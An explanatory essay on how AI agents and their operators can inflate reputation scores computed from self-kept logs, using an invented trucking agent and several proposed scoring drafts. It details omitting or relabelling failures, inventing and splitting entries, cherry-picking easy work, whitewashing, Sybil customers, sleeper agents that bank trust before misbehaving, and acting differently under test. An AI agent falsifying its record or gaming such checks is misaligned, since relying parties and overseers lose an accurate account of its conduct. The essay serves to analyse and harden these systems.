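# How AI Agents Can Manipulate Reputation Scores Computed from Their Own Records

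## From an agent's conduct to its score

A reputation system collects information about how someone behaved in past dealings and gives it to strangers who are deciding whether to deal with them. Online marketplaces such as eBay have long run such systems, mostly using ratings that buyers and sellers leave for each other. In 2026 several developers proposed reputation systems for AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that book transport, buy goods or write software with little supervision. A firm that wants to hire an unfamiliar agent is in much the same position as an eBay buyer.

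Instead of using ratings, some proposals compute a score from the agent's logged history with a public formula. This removes reviewers' moods and grudges from the process, but it also makes the log valuable, and the agent or the company that runs it often keeps that log. *The Agent Record* (2026), a proposed log format, mentions that agents now make claims about their own past conduct. If an agent making such claims also decides what enters the log, it can game the score, which means raising it without improving the conduct behind it.

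### One late truck

Take an invented agent, Porter, that books trucks for small manufacturers. Its operator is a software company that configures Porter and collects its fees. A scoring service turns Porter's history into a number. The relying party, here a furniture maker, uses the number to decide whether to trust Porter with a shipment. (In practice one company may play several of these parts. A marketplace can keep the log, compute the score and act on it.)

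An earlier customer asks Porter for a truck to bring twelve pallets to Rotterdam by noon on Friday, and the truck arrives at four. Porter's conduct is what it actually did, whether or not anything recorded it.

The operator's logging code then adds an entry to Porter's record, the stored list from which the score is computed. The entry holds a job number, a date and one of two outcomes, "completed" or "failed". A delivery four hours late has to be recorded as one or the other, and the operator decided which when it wrote the code. Either way, the entry doesn't show that the delivery was late, even though nobody has lied yet.

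The operator sends the record to the scoring service, which applies its formula. Suppose the formula is

score = 100 × (completed jobs + 1) / (all jobs + 2)

where the added 1 and 2 keep an agent with a single lucky job from scoring 100. Before the Rotterdam job Porter had 48 entries, 43 of them "completed", so its score was 100 × 44/50 = 88. If the late delivery goes in as completed, the score becomes 88.2. If it goes in as failed, 86.3. The service controls the formula and how far back the history counts. It has no hand in the entries.

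The furniture maker then uses the score to decide how large a deposit to require from an agent against failed deliveries. It asks for half the value of the job if the score is below 90, and a tenth if it is 90 or more. On a €4,000 shipment, a two-point difference in Porter's score determines whether its operator has to put down €2,000 or €400.

Actual proposals attach money to scores in a similar way. *SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) proposes a score from 0 to 1,000, based on success rates and volume of work, for agents that sell services in a marketplace. The marketplace holds a share of the buyer's payment in escrow until the agent delivers, and a higher score reduces that share. For an agent at 700, it holds $440 of a $1,000 payment and releases the rest at once. Abbababa's *Agent Trust Score*, which the vendor documents for its own platform, caps the value of the jobs an agent may take,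 from $10 at the lowest scores to no limit at 100 and above. The cap rises only at certain thresholds, so a few points are worth far more than the others. Going from 59 to 60 raises it from $500 to $1,000, while going from 51 to 52 doesn't change it.

### What a deterministic score guarantees

Porter's score is deterministic, meaning that a fixed formula computes it from the record, so the same record always gives the same number. Stone defines "deterministic" the same way for SwarmScore and adds that the calculation involves no randomness or human judgment. Anyone with the record can redo the arithmetic, so a scoring service that favours a friend or marks down a competitor risks being caught.

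The client may not have the record, though. Stone describes three levels of checking. At the lightest, which he expects of typical marketplaces, the client only verifies the digital signature on the score certificate, which shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Recomputing the score requires the transaction data, and a full audit requires an outside auditor to request the logs.

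The arithmetic can also go wrong. Stone warns implementers about rounding, time zones and job statuses that should not count. The sample certificate in his draft, presumably by mistake, gives one component of the score as 455 in one field and 456 in another. His formula yields 456, so the printed total of 759 should be 760.

A bigger limitation is that even when everyone computes the score correctly, a deterministic formula can't ensure that the record is an accurate and complete account of the agent's conduct. Suppose Porter completed 43 of 48 jobs and logged them all, while a rival completed 43 of 60 but left twelve failures out of its log. Their actual success rates are about 90 percent and 72 percent. Because their records contain the same counts, the formula gives both agents a score of 88, and every recomputation will produce the same result.

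A public formula also lets Porter or its operator work out how an entry will change the score before writing it. From a score of 88, one more success adds about 0.2 points and one more failure takes away about 1.7. Ten successes in a row would bring the score to exactly 90 and cut the deposit. Leaving out two of the five logged failures would bring it to 91.7 immediately. Porter can also use the formula to assess jobs before accepting them, since a job raises the expected score only if its chance of success is above 88 percent.

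Keeping the formula secret would slow manipulation somewhat, because the operator would have to learn by trial which entries raise the score. But relying parties could no longer recompute the score, which was the main reason for wanting a deterministic one.

### Who writes the record

Porter's history is self-recorded, meaning that the scored agent or its operator writes the entries or selects what to write. Dembowski (2026), who proposes a tamper-evident log for agents, states the basic objection to ordinary logs of this kind, which is that the same software produces both the actions and the evidence about them. Someone else writes the other kinds of record, and each kind misses some of what the agent does.

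| Record | Who writes it | What it can cover | How the agent can still influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recorded history | The agent or its operator | In principle, everything the agent does | Choosing and wording the entries |
| Customer ratings | Customers | What customers notice and bother to rate | Choosing its customers, or controlling some of them |
| Test results | An evaluator | The tasks that the evaluator sets | Behaving differently when it recognises a test |
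| Marketplace log | The marketplace | Jobs that pass through that marketplace | Choosing which jobs to take there |

Self-recorded histories have one advantage, which is that they can cover work nobody else sees. An agent may work across many services at night, often with nobody else watching. The registries in ERC-8004, a proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, would store customer feedback, such as a rating for a late truck. But the customer will not know whether Porter also read correspondence it should not have read. An evaluator might find out if the test resembles real work closely enough. Stone plans disguised test prompts for the second version of SwarmScore for roughly this purpose. The first version relies on marketplace records, and Stone requires marketplaces to audit the outcomes and keep transaction logs that nobody can rewrite.

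An independent record is a record of the same events kept by a party that neither the agent nor its operator controls. It can expose false entries only about the events it covers. A marketplace's log of forty jobs by Porter can expose a false entry about one of those jobs, but not about the two hundred jobs Porter did elsewhere.

### A score with an issuer's signature

The *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) has an authority called the issuer compute each agent's score. The specification, AGTP-TRUST for short, is one of a family of drafts for an Agent Transfer Protocol, a proposed set of rules for how agents and servers identify and address each other. The issuer signs each score, which ranges from 0 to 1, together with the time it was computed. New agents start between 0.40 and 0.60.

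Before acting on a score, a relying party must check that the signature is valid, the number is within the scale, the score is recent enough, and the issuer is one it recognises. Hood suggests that the score be at most 24 hours old for a simple query and 30 seconds old for a purchase. The relying party may then send requests from low-scoring agents to a human reviewer, grant those agents narrower permissions, or refuse to delegate work to them.

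None of those checks examines the record, so a score of 0.9 that the issuer computed from a flattering log would pass them all. Hood also leaves the formula to the issuer, as its intellectual property, so outsiders may not be able to recompute an AGTP-TRUST score, although he recommends that issuers publish a description of their method. He acknowledges that a compromised issuer could give any agent under its authority any score. He recommends countering inflation by giving no weight to properties that an agent attests about itself. That seems right, but he still lists as an open item the method for computing behavioural history, the input where a self-recorded log would matter most.

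Hood models agent scoring on credit bureaus and invites companies such as Experian and Equifax to score agents. A bureau gets its evidence about a borrower from lenders and public registries. A lender that has lost money has no reason to hide the missed payment, whereas an operator does have a reason to hide a failed job. A companion draft on logging by Hood (2026) has a governance platform run the log, so that the audited party cannot forge its own records. In the May 2026 version, however, the entries cover only an agent's identity (its creation, changes of status and revocation), so they would not show whether the truck came on time.

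The texts by Hood, Stone and Dembowski, and *The Agent Record*, are Internet-Drafts. Anyone can write one, and they appear in a public directory of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. According to the IETF, drafts have no formal status and do not necessarily have any standing unless, for instance, a working group adopts them or the IETF approves them as RFCs, its finished specifications. Hood and Stone submitted theirs as individuals. The drafts are good evidence of what developers want to build, but they are proposals rather than adopted standards.

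### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The trouble with Porter's deposit is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern in 1997 with the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

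*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four possible causes of the collapse. In its basic model, a regulator wants some goal G but can only act on a proxy M, so it accepts every case where M reaches a threshold c. For reputation, the regulator is the relying party, G is the quality of an agent's conduct, M is the agent's score, and c is the furniture maker's threshold of 90.

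Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. If M equals G plus a random error, selecting for high M also selects for lucky errors. Suppose 1,000 agents have each done ten jobs, and each agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at any job. About 107 will have a perfect record by chance alone, and a relying party that hires only from those 107 should still expect one job in five to fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct the estimate (the 1 and 2 added in Porter's formula are a crude correction of this type). Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable. Both seem right, because the correction lowers an inflated estimate but adds no information about an agent beyond its ten jobs.

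The damage from noise depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum, M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. A log that operators can pad without limit might plausibly produce such errors, in which case higher scores near the top of the ranking would tend to go with worse conduct.

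Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection favors proxy values so extreme that the proxy's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among agents with two to twenty disputes per hundred jobs, fewer disputes probably mean better work. A relying party that insists on no disputes in 5,000 jobs is selecting outside that range, and may get agents whose customers never inspect the work. *Embedded Agency* points out that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the relationship can change sharply.

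In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the correlation between proxy and goal. Suppose a marketplace notices that agents with long records serve customers better, mainly because bad agents lose their customers before their records get long. To raise quality, it gives every newcomer a hundred practice jobs. The newcomers now have long records but serve customers no better than before. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) states that where the relationship between proxy and goal is not causal, intervening on one may fail to affect the other.

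Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with goals of its own. Hood counts time in service towards behavioural history, with older agents scoring higher if their history is clean. An operator who knows this could register a hundred agents in January, leave them idle and put them to work in December with eleven spotless months each. (An issuer could decline to count idle time. Hood leaves that open.)

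The causal and adversarial variants differ in who acts. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a teacher who changes grades, which is causal if the teacher is the regulator and adversarial if the teacher is being regulated. Similarly, changing "failed" to "completed" in Porter's record makes the score equally inaccurate whether the marketplace or the operator does it, but the remedy depends on which of them made the change.

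Relying parties create much of the motive for gaming a score. Manheim and Garrabrant model an incentive as adding the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal. Porter's operator used to want fees, and the furniture maker's deposit rule makes it want points as well. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after a perhaps apocryphal story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. An adversary can also game a metric through the other variants without making any false entries, for example by making ordinary noise worse or by pushing the metric into its extreme range.

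### Four points of manipulation

Porter's operator can influence the formula's inputs at four points, but it cannot change the formula itself or the furniture maker's threshold.

Porter can raise its score through its choice of tasks. It can turn down the difficult routes and accept many short, simple ones, while logging every job honestly. Stone lists cherry-picking easy tasks and inflating volume with low-value transactions among the known attacks on SwarmScore.

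The entries are the most obvious target. The operator can leave out an event that belongs in the record (omission), or invent an event or misreport the outcome of a real one (fabrication). Stone's list includes a subtler case, the back-dated transaction, which matters because SwarmScore counts only the last 90 days.

A score is attached to an agent's name, so Porter's operator can escape a bad record by retiring the name and running the same software under a new one. This is called whitewashing. Under AGTP-TRUST, the renamed agent would start near 0.5, which is an improvement if its old score had fallen to 0.2.

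An agent can also manipulate its score through its counterparties, the customers on the other side of each job. Stone warns of agents that trade with buyer accounts they control. Such accounts are Sybil identities, multiple identities that one party controls but that pass for separate parties. Porter's operator could open a customer account, order a truck from its own agent, pay itself and report the delivery as completed. Every field in the entry could be true, since the truck may really have driven to Rotterdam.

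## How a truthful record can still earn a misleading score

Suppose Porter's operator now records every job with its true outcome, works only for real customers and never changes the agent's name. Porter's score can still mislead the furniture maker, because the operator chooses which jobs Porter takes and when. SwarmScore V1 is a convenient formula for showing this, because Stone publishes every step.

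### The SwarmScore formula

SwarmScore uses Conduit sessions and AP2 transactions from the last 90 days. In a Conduit session, the agent performs a browser task, such as booking a truck on a haulier's website, through Conduit, a verification tool from Stone's company. An AP2 transaction is a paid job under the Agent Payments Protocol, with the buyer's money held in escrow.

For each kind, let n be the number of events and s the number of successes. The formula multiplies the success rate, s/n, by a volume factor that rises in a straight line with n until it reaches 1, at 100 sessions or 50 transactions:

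Conduit part = 400 × (s/n) × min(1, n/100)

AP2 part = 600 × (s/n) × min(1, n/50)

Each part is rounded down to a whole number, and the score is their sum, at most 1,000. Stone gives transactions the larger share because they involve higher stakes.

The marketplace then computes an escrow modifier, 1 − score/1250, with a minimum of 0.25, and holds that fraction of the buyer's payment. The modifier reaches its minimum at a score of 938, so points above that don't reduce the hold. The score also helps determine the agent's tier. STANDARD requires 700 points, 50 sessions and 25 transactions. ELITE requires 850 points, 100 sessions and 50 transactions, and makes the agent eligible for premium features.

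Two people who recompute a score also have to round the same way. A one-point error like the one in Stone's sample certificate can arise without any misprint. For 58 successes in 100 sessions, the exact Conduit part is 232, but floating-point arithmetic stores 0.58 as a slightly smaller number, so the product is just under 232 and rounding down gives 231. One point rarely matters unless the agent's score is at 700 or 850. Stone advises implementers to use decimal or integer-safe arithmetic, but only in a section he marks as informative rather than binding.

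### Failures that cost no points

The volume factor is there to stop a lucky newcomer from outranking an experienced agent, and it does. One success in one session earns 4 points, while 76 successes in 80 sessions earn 304. But up to 100 sessions the factor is simply n/100, so n cancels out:

400 × (s/n) × (n/100) = 4s

The number of sessions cancels out of the Conduit part for the first 100 sessions, leaving 4 points per success regardless of failures. An agent with 76 successful sessions gets 304 points whether it had 4 failures or 24. After 100 sessions, the volume factor stays at 1 and the Conduit part becomes 400 × s/n, where s is the number of successes and n is the number of sessions. An agent with 76 successes in 120 sessions therefore gets 253 points. The same cancellation makes the AP2 part 12 points per success up to 50 transactions.

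This makes Porter's best policy change abruptly after its fiftieth transaction. Before that, any job with any chance of success raises its expected score. A delivery with a 5 percent chance of success adds 0.6 points on average. If it fails, the customer bears the loss, and Porter may lose its fee but no points. After the fiftieth transaction, as under its own formula, Porter gains only from jobs that are more likely to succeed than its average so far, so it should start turning down difficult work.

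Failures can even lift an agent into a higher tier. Suppose an agent has 90 sessions and 45 transactions, all successful. Its score is 360 + 540 = 900 points, which is enough for ELITE, but it has too few sessions and transactions, so it is STANDARD. If it then fails ten sessions and five transactions in a row, its score is still 900, and it now has the 100 sessions and 50 transactions that ELITE requires, so it moves up to ELITE.

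An agent can't reach 850 points under SwarmScore without many successes, but once it has them, the remaining requirement for tier advancement is a number of sessions, and failed sessions count toward it just as successful ones do. Stone (2026) was therefore half right when he wrote, in a message about session-count farming to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, that tier advancement takes sustained high-volume performance, "not just session count".

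This defect looks easy to repair by basing both the tiers and the volume factor on successes. The success rate would still be an average over whatever work the agent chose to do.

### Choosing easy work

Suppose Porter succeeds on 98 percent of easy routes, which connect two cities on the same motorway, and 70 percent of hard ones, which involve customs and ferries. Suppose also that these rates hold for both its browser sessions and its paid jobs, and that the record shows every outcome correctly.

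| Porter's work in 90 days | Conduit part | AP2 part | Score | Held from a $1,000 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard sessions, 50 hard jobs | 280 | 420 | 700 | $440 |
| The same, plus 100 easy sessions and 50 easy jobs | 336 | 504 | 840 | $328 |
| The same, plus 200 easy sessions and 100 easy jobs | 354 | 532 | 886 | $291 |
| Only easy work, 100 sessions and 50 jobs | 392 | 588 | 980 | $250 |

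Between the first row and the third, Porter moves from the bottom of STANDARD into ELITE without getting any better at hard routes. It needs only about 54 percent of its work to be easy to reach ELITE. The score doesn't mislead a customer with an easy route, because Porter will deliver. But a customer with a hard route who picks Porter because of its 886 points still has a three in ten chance of a failed delivery.

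The formula also leaves out job value. Fifty successful transactions at $5 each earn the same 600 points as fifty at $5,000. An agent that also has 100 successful sessions reaches a score of 1,000 after $250 of paid work. If a buyer then puts $10,000 in escrow, the marketplace holds $2,500 and the agent gets $7,500 before delivering anything.

Stone lists both practices as known attacks. He refers readers to Section 15 of the draft for a full treatment, but that section contains only a one-sentence standard notice about registry assignments. He does acknowledge that SwarmScore V1 doesn't measure honesty, breadth of skill, safety behaviour, availability, goal alignment or reliability beyond 90 days, and he encourages operators to use it as one signal among several.

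The 90-day window lets an agent use past successes to offset later failures. Suppose an agent has 100 sessions and 50 transactions, all successful, for a score of 1,000. If it fails its next sixteen transactions before any of the earlier events leave the window, its AP2 part falls to 454 and its score to 854. The hold on a $1,000 payment rises from $250 to about $317, but the agent keeps its ELITE tier. It would lose that tier with a seventeenth failure. Each failure stops counting after 90 days.

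### Banked goodwill and short memories

Porter's own formula, (completed + 1)/(all + 2), has no free failures, since each one lowers the result. It is the simplest case of a rule that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, introduced for electronic commerce. The rule treats an agent's chance of success as an unknown number, starts from a guess about it (the prior, in the form of a beta distribution) and updates the guess after every outcome. After v successes and f failures, the expected chance of success is

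(α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

where α and β describe the prior. They work like α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures that the agent has before it starts. Porter's formula sets both to 1.

The statistics behind the rule are sound if the agent's chance of success stays the same from job to job. An agent that picks its jobs, or behaves well only until its reputation is high enough, breaks that assumption. After 100 successes without a failure, an agent can fail ten times in a row and keep a value of at least 0.90. After 1,000 successes it can fail 110 times, so the number of tolerated failures grows almost in proportion to past successes.

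Some newer systems make long histories heavier still. SuperLocalMemory, which Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes, is a memory store that several AI agents on one computer can share. An agent that writes false information there may mislead all the others, so the software keeps a trust value for each agent and blocks it from writing or deleting once the value drops below 0.3. Trust starts at 1.0 and changes with each signal about the agent's behaviour:

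new trust = old trust + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here n is the number of signals so far and δ is the size of the new one, such as +0.01 for consistent writes and −0.03 for flagged content. Bhardwaj makes negative signals larger than positive ones so that trust is harder to gain than to lose. He includes the divisor so that trust changes more slowly as signals accumulate, but this works against the first aim. A flag lowers trust by 0.03 for a new agent but by only 0.003 for an agent with 900 earlier signals.

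A new agent's trust falls from 1.0 to 0.304 after 26 flags, and the 27th gets it blocked. An agent whose trust is at 1.0 after 900 earlier signals is blocked only after 263 flags. In general, blocking an agent with n earlier signals takes about 0.26 × (n + 100) flags, so an agent can make many more bad writes before being blocked if it first makes many harmless ones. This calculation assumes that trust can't exceed 1.0, but Bhardwaj's equation contains no such ceiling. Without one, 900 signals of +0.01 would raise trust to about 3.3, and blocking the agent would then take more than 1,700 flags.

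Bhardwaj did test what he calls a sleeper, an agent that behaved normally for 100 operations and then began to inject contradictory content. Its trust fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough for a block. However, the reported tests used a beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which starts agents at 0.667, instead of the equation above. Even with that equation, the test would have been too short to expose the problem, because an agent with 100 earlier signals needs only about 53 flags to be blocked.

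A moving average has the opposite weakness. Attestix's *Reputation Scoring Guide*, the maker's documentation for a toolkit that tracks agents' trustworthiness, gives each new outcome a weight of 0.08:

new score = 0.92 × old score + 0.08 × outcome

A success counts as 1, a partial success as 0.5 and a failure as 0. A failure therefore immediately leaves the score 0.08 lower than a success would. Each later outcome multiplies that gap by 0.92, so after 25 of them the gap is 0.08 × 0.92²⁵, or about 0.01. An operator can remove most of a failure's effect on the score by running 25 easy jobs before an important customer looks at it.

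With such a rule, the order of successes and failures can matter more than how many there are. Suppose two agents start with a score of 0.5 and each have 80 successes and 20 failures. The agent whose failures all come first ends at 0.999, while the one whose failures all come last ends at 0.19. This difference is reasonable if the agents changed over time, for example because the first agent's operator fixed a bug. But an operator can also raise the final score by scheduling difficult jobs early and easy ones just before the score counts.

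Attestix labels agents with a score of 0.70 or more "Trusted" and describes them as safe for autonomous delegation. If the neutral starting score is 0.5, a new agent reaches that threshold after seven successes. An agent near 1.0 can fail four times in a row and keep the label. According to the guide, an agent with no recent interactions will also drift toward neutral. An average that changes only when an outcome arrives wouldn't drift, so the software must apply another rule. If the drift works in both directions, an agent with a score of 0.2 can raise it by staying inactive.

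A score with a long memory is steady, but an agent can keep a good score from its past behavior after it starts behaving badly. A score with a short memory reflects real changes quickly, but an agent's bad behavior also soon stops counting against it.

### A score before any evidence

Every formula also needs a starting value for an agent or item with no history, and that value can outweigh later evidence. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a store of programming advice that AI agents at the software company SAP can search. Each entry answers one question and has a trust score from 0 to 10. The score rates each entry rather than an agent, but the entries come from agents' own notes, so the problem is similar.

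An entry gets 2 points for containing a working example, 1 for stating caveats and 1 for being less than 30 days old (this last point then shrinks to zero by the age of two years). Votes supply the rest, up to 4 points from agents and up to 2 from people. To keep a few early votes from dominating, the formula mixes the share of upvotes, R, with a prior of 0.5:

B = (vR + 0.5m) / (v + m)

Here v is the number of votes and m is the weight of the prior, which is 10 for agents' votes and 3 for human votes. The agent part is 4B and the human part is 2B. With no votes, B is 0.5, so the two parts add up to 2 + 1 = 3 points. A new entry with an example and a caveat has 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 7.0 points before anyone has tried the advice.

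Dhanyamraju and Raghav show that the prior works as they intended. Three upvotes from agents and one from a person raise the entry only from 7.0 to 7.71. The same damping also limits how far downvotes can lower a bad entry's score. If ten agents and three people all vote against it, it still scores 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. A fresh entry without an example or a caveat scores 1 + 3 + 1.5 = 5.5 if ten agents and three people all vote for it. So an entry that every voter rejected can score the same as one they all approved, because the entries differ in format.

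Anyone who knows the formula can see that adding a code sample and a line of caveats raises the score more than a good deal of approval does. Those additions may well make advice more useful on average, but Dhanyamraju and Raghav have not checked this. They state that they have not calibrated the score against success on later tasks, and they acknowledge that the system may serve an entry that is wrong but doesn't look suspicious until enough negative feedback arrives.

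### How the rules perform under attack

Calculations like these show what an agent could do to a formula, but not how much harm would result. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several rules in a setting where reputation determines influence. Ten language-model agents answer the same question, and an aggregation rule combines their answers, giving more weight to agents with a better history. Three of the ten are malicious. In two of the seven attacks, the malicious agents answer honestly until they have a good reputation, then start submitting wrong answers.

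Zhang and colleagues compared existing rules, including beta reputation, EigenTrust (which spreads trust through a network of peers), TrueSkill (a rating system for players of online games), the composite score of a project called Babylon, and a single running average of each agent's quality. They also included plain majority voting, which uses no history. Their own system, MiniRep, also checks the current answer. A small language model estimates whether each answer is correct, another model checks for signs of manipulation, and an agent with a suspicious answer loses influence on that question regardless of its record. MiniRep also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model.

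Every rule received the same stored answers to 100 tasks from each of three datasets, covering mathematics, programming and emotion labelling in text. Zhang and colleagues tried 112 combinations of attack, agent line-up and choice of malicious agents per dataset. In mathematics, MiniRep averaged 62.0 percent correct under attack, against 54.4 percent for beta reputation, the best existing rule. In programming, MiniRep beat the best alternative by 0.2 points. In emotion labelling, it led on exact matches but trailed beta reputation on a measure that gives partial credit.

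The attacks that first build a reputation are closest to the case of an agent exploiting goodwill it has earned. Zhang and colleagues single out eight programming conditions for these attacks. MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of them, by one to three tasks out of a hundred, tied in two and lost in one. They call their results descriptive point estimates and claim no statistical significance. The experiment therefore supports checking current behaviour as well as history for the mathematics tasks, but only weakly supports it elsewhere.

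It also reports that, with no attackers present, plain majority voting did better than every existing reputation rule on three of the four measures. Weighting agents by how they had done on earlier tasks made the group's answers slightly worse on those measures, or at least no better. One reason may be that the rules received estimates of the quality of earlier answers rather than the correct solutions, as would often be the case outside a laboratory. Under attack, however, the reputation rules did better than majority voting.

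### Making repeated failures cost more

If good history buys bad conduct at a constant rate, an obvious remedy is to raise the price. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, study how. In their simulations, agents compete, for instance by marketing products on a social network, and can report each other for breaking the rules. Some agents file false reports to get rid of competitors. The platform therefore gives every agent a reputation as a reporter, based on how many of its reports turned out valid (v) and false (f), and less reputable agents have less power to trigger an investigation. The formula is beta reputation with α = 2 and β = 1, except that a penalty term φ(f) takes the place of f:

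reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + φ(f))

A newcomer starts with a score of 2/3, which is also the level at which a single report is enough to trigger an investigation. Ye and Steinhardt compare three penalties for false reports. Under the symmetric penalty, a false report counts as much as a valid one. Under the fixed asymmetric penalty, it counts three times as much. Under the escalating penalty, the first false report counts three times as much, the second six times, the third nine times and so on, so the total penalty grows with the square of the number of false reports, f. The last column of the table applies their formulas to an agent that files 300 reports.

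| Penalty | φ(f) | Long-run reputation if half of all reports are false | Share of false reports that keeps reputation above 2/3 in the long run | Most false reports among 300 without falling below 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | f | 0.50 | Less than 1/3 | 100 |
| Fixed asymmetric | 3f | 0.25 | Less than 1/7 | 42 |
| Escalating | 3f(f + 1)/2 | 0 | None | 9 |

A fixed penalty, however heavy, only changes how many valid reports an agent needs to offset each false one, so the agent can still keep up some mixture of the two forever. The escalating penalty prevents this because the credit from valid reports grows in proportion to their number, while the total penalty for false reports grows with the square of theirs.

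The proofs depend on some strong assumptions. They cover only one agent, and the long-run results require it to keep the share of false reports constant. They leave out mistakes by the verifier, coordination between agents, and agents that adapt to their current reputation. Ye and Steinhardt therefore call the results necessary but not sufficient, because a rule must withstand this simple strategy to withstand clever ones, but may still fail against them.

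Their simulations support the same conclusion. They ran three environments with four types of bad agent, and measured how well each rule led to the removal of rule-breakers rather than compliant agents. The escalating penalty did better than the symmetric one in 10 of the 12 settings. No rule was best everywhere, and in a simulated fishery the symmetric penalty was clearly better against one type of bad agent. The main comparison doesn't include the fixed asymmetric penalty, so the evidence against that penalty is purely mathematical. The runs also lasted only 15 rounds, far too few for the long-run differences in the table to appear.

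Applying the escalating penalty to a job score would cause a problem that doesn't arise with reports, because an agent can refrain from filing false reports but no agent that books trucks can avoid every failure. With the same formula, an honest agent that succeeds in 98 percent of its jobs would score 0.91 after 100 jobs, 0.61 after 1,000 and 0.24 after 5,000. It would fall below a newcomer's 0.67 just by staying in business, which would give its operator a good reason to abandon its name and start again under a new one. Counting only recent failures would help, but it would also bring back the short memory. Escalation seems better suited to events that are nearly always deliberate, such as a forged delivery note, than to ordinary failures.

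### Effort that the score does not count

Even a formula with sensible penalties, a good window and a correction for difficulty would count only some of the things that customers care about. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this situation in 1991, using what is called the multitask model. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The argument needs four premises, and we can check each of them against Porter.

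For a truthful record to earn a misleading score, the customer has to want more than one thing. The furniture maker wants its pallets to arrive on time, and it also wants Porter to keep its price list confidential and check the haulier's insurance.

The reward has to depend on only some of those things. Porter's score counts completed deliveries and doesn't reflect the insurance check unless a truck crashes.

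More effort on one task has to make effort on the others harder. Software doesn't get tired, but its operator has a limited number of engineers and pays for computing time. An hour spent making Porter's bookings more reliable can't also be spent improving how it handles confidential documents.

Finally, whoever divides up the effort has to respond to the reward. Porter's operator does, because of the deposit. Porter itself needn't want anything.

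If all four hold, a larger reward for the measured task draws effort to it until another hour is worth the same on either task. Suppose the operator has 100 engineering hours a month and spends a hours on punctuality and b hours on care. The customer's benefit is √a + √b, so each additional hour on a task helps less than the one before. The operator places some value on care even without a reward, and maximises w√a + √b, where w is how strongly the score rewards punctuality. If w is 1, the operator splits the hours evenly and the customer's benefit is 14.1. If w is 2, it spends 80 hours on punctuality and the benefit is 13.4. If w is 3, it spends 90 and the benefit is 12.6. As w rises, punctuality and an honestly computed score both improve, while the customer's total benefit falls.

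The third premise is the most open to dispute. The operator in the example can't add hours, but a real operator might hire another engineer when punctuality pays better, and the customer could then gain overall. Some work also improves both punctuality and care. A test suite that catches wrong delivery addresses may also catch leaked price lists, in which case rewarding punctuality would increase care. The argument applies most clearly where the unmeasured work is separate from the measured work and has no visible result in ordinary business, as with the insurance check.

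Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, it can be best to weaken the reward for tasks that are easy to measure, or even to pay a fixed wage. For the furniture maker, that would mean asking every agent for a similar deposit, whatever its score. The furniture maker would then have less influence on how punctual agents are, and would have to decide whether the insurance checks are worth the late trucks.

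## Leaving out failures and inventing successes

In the examples so far, Porter's operator logged each job as it happened. Suppose the operator now logs whatever helps the score. Porter's score is still 88 under its own formula, from 43 completed jobs out of 48, and Porter has just failed another job.

### How to falsify a record

The operator can leave out the failed job, which is omission, and the score stays at 88. The operator can also relabel the failure as "completed", a form of fabrication that raises the score slightly.

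The operator can also log the failure and invent successful jobs to make up for it. Porter would need eight invented jobs to get back above 88. At a success rate s, hiding one failure raises the score as much as inventing s/(1 − s) successes. That is about seven at 88 percent and 49 at 98 percent, so hiding a failure is most useful to agents that already have high success rates.

Splitting turns one success into several. Suppose Porter's next truck arrives on time with twelve pallets. Recording this as one delivery would raise the score from 88 to 88.2, while recording it as twelve would raise the score to 90.3 and cut the deposit. If the record's rules call for one entry per shipment, eleven of those entries are fabricated, but if the rules don't define a job, it is hard to show that any entry is false.

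The operator can also delay an entry until it knows the outcome. If it eventually writes every entry, the record is only late, although a customer who checks on Friday won't see a failure that the operator logs on Monday. But waiting also lets the operator record the successes and leave out the failures. If it had opened an entry before the truck left, it would have to delete that entry to hide a failure.

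A customer can dispute an invented or relabelled delivery, but an omission leaves no false statement to contradict.

### Cases without a clear lie

Suppose a haulier's website rejects Porter's booking and accepts it five minutes later. The logging code keeps one line per job and overwrites "failed" with "completed". This is correct if each entry stands for a job, but it omits a failure if each entry stands for an attempt. The customer probably doesn't care about those five minutes. But the same code would overwrite the record of a missed Friday delivery when a second truck arrives on Monday, and the final entry would look the same in both cases.

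A task can also end before anything is logged. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined runs of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do chores in simulated apps and write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Advani set aside 3,120 runs in which the agent had stopped partway and written nothing. A score computed from that database would miss all of them. The abandoned tasks belong in the record, so leaving them out is omission even if nobody meant to hide anything. An operator who notices the gap and doesn't fix the code is more to blame.

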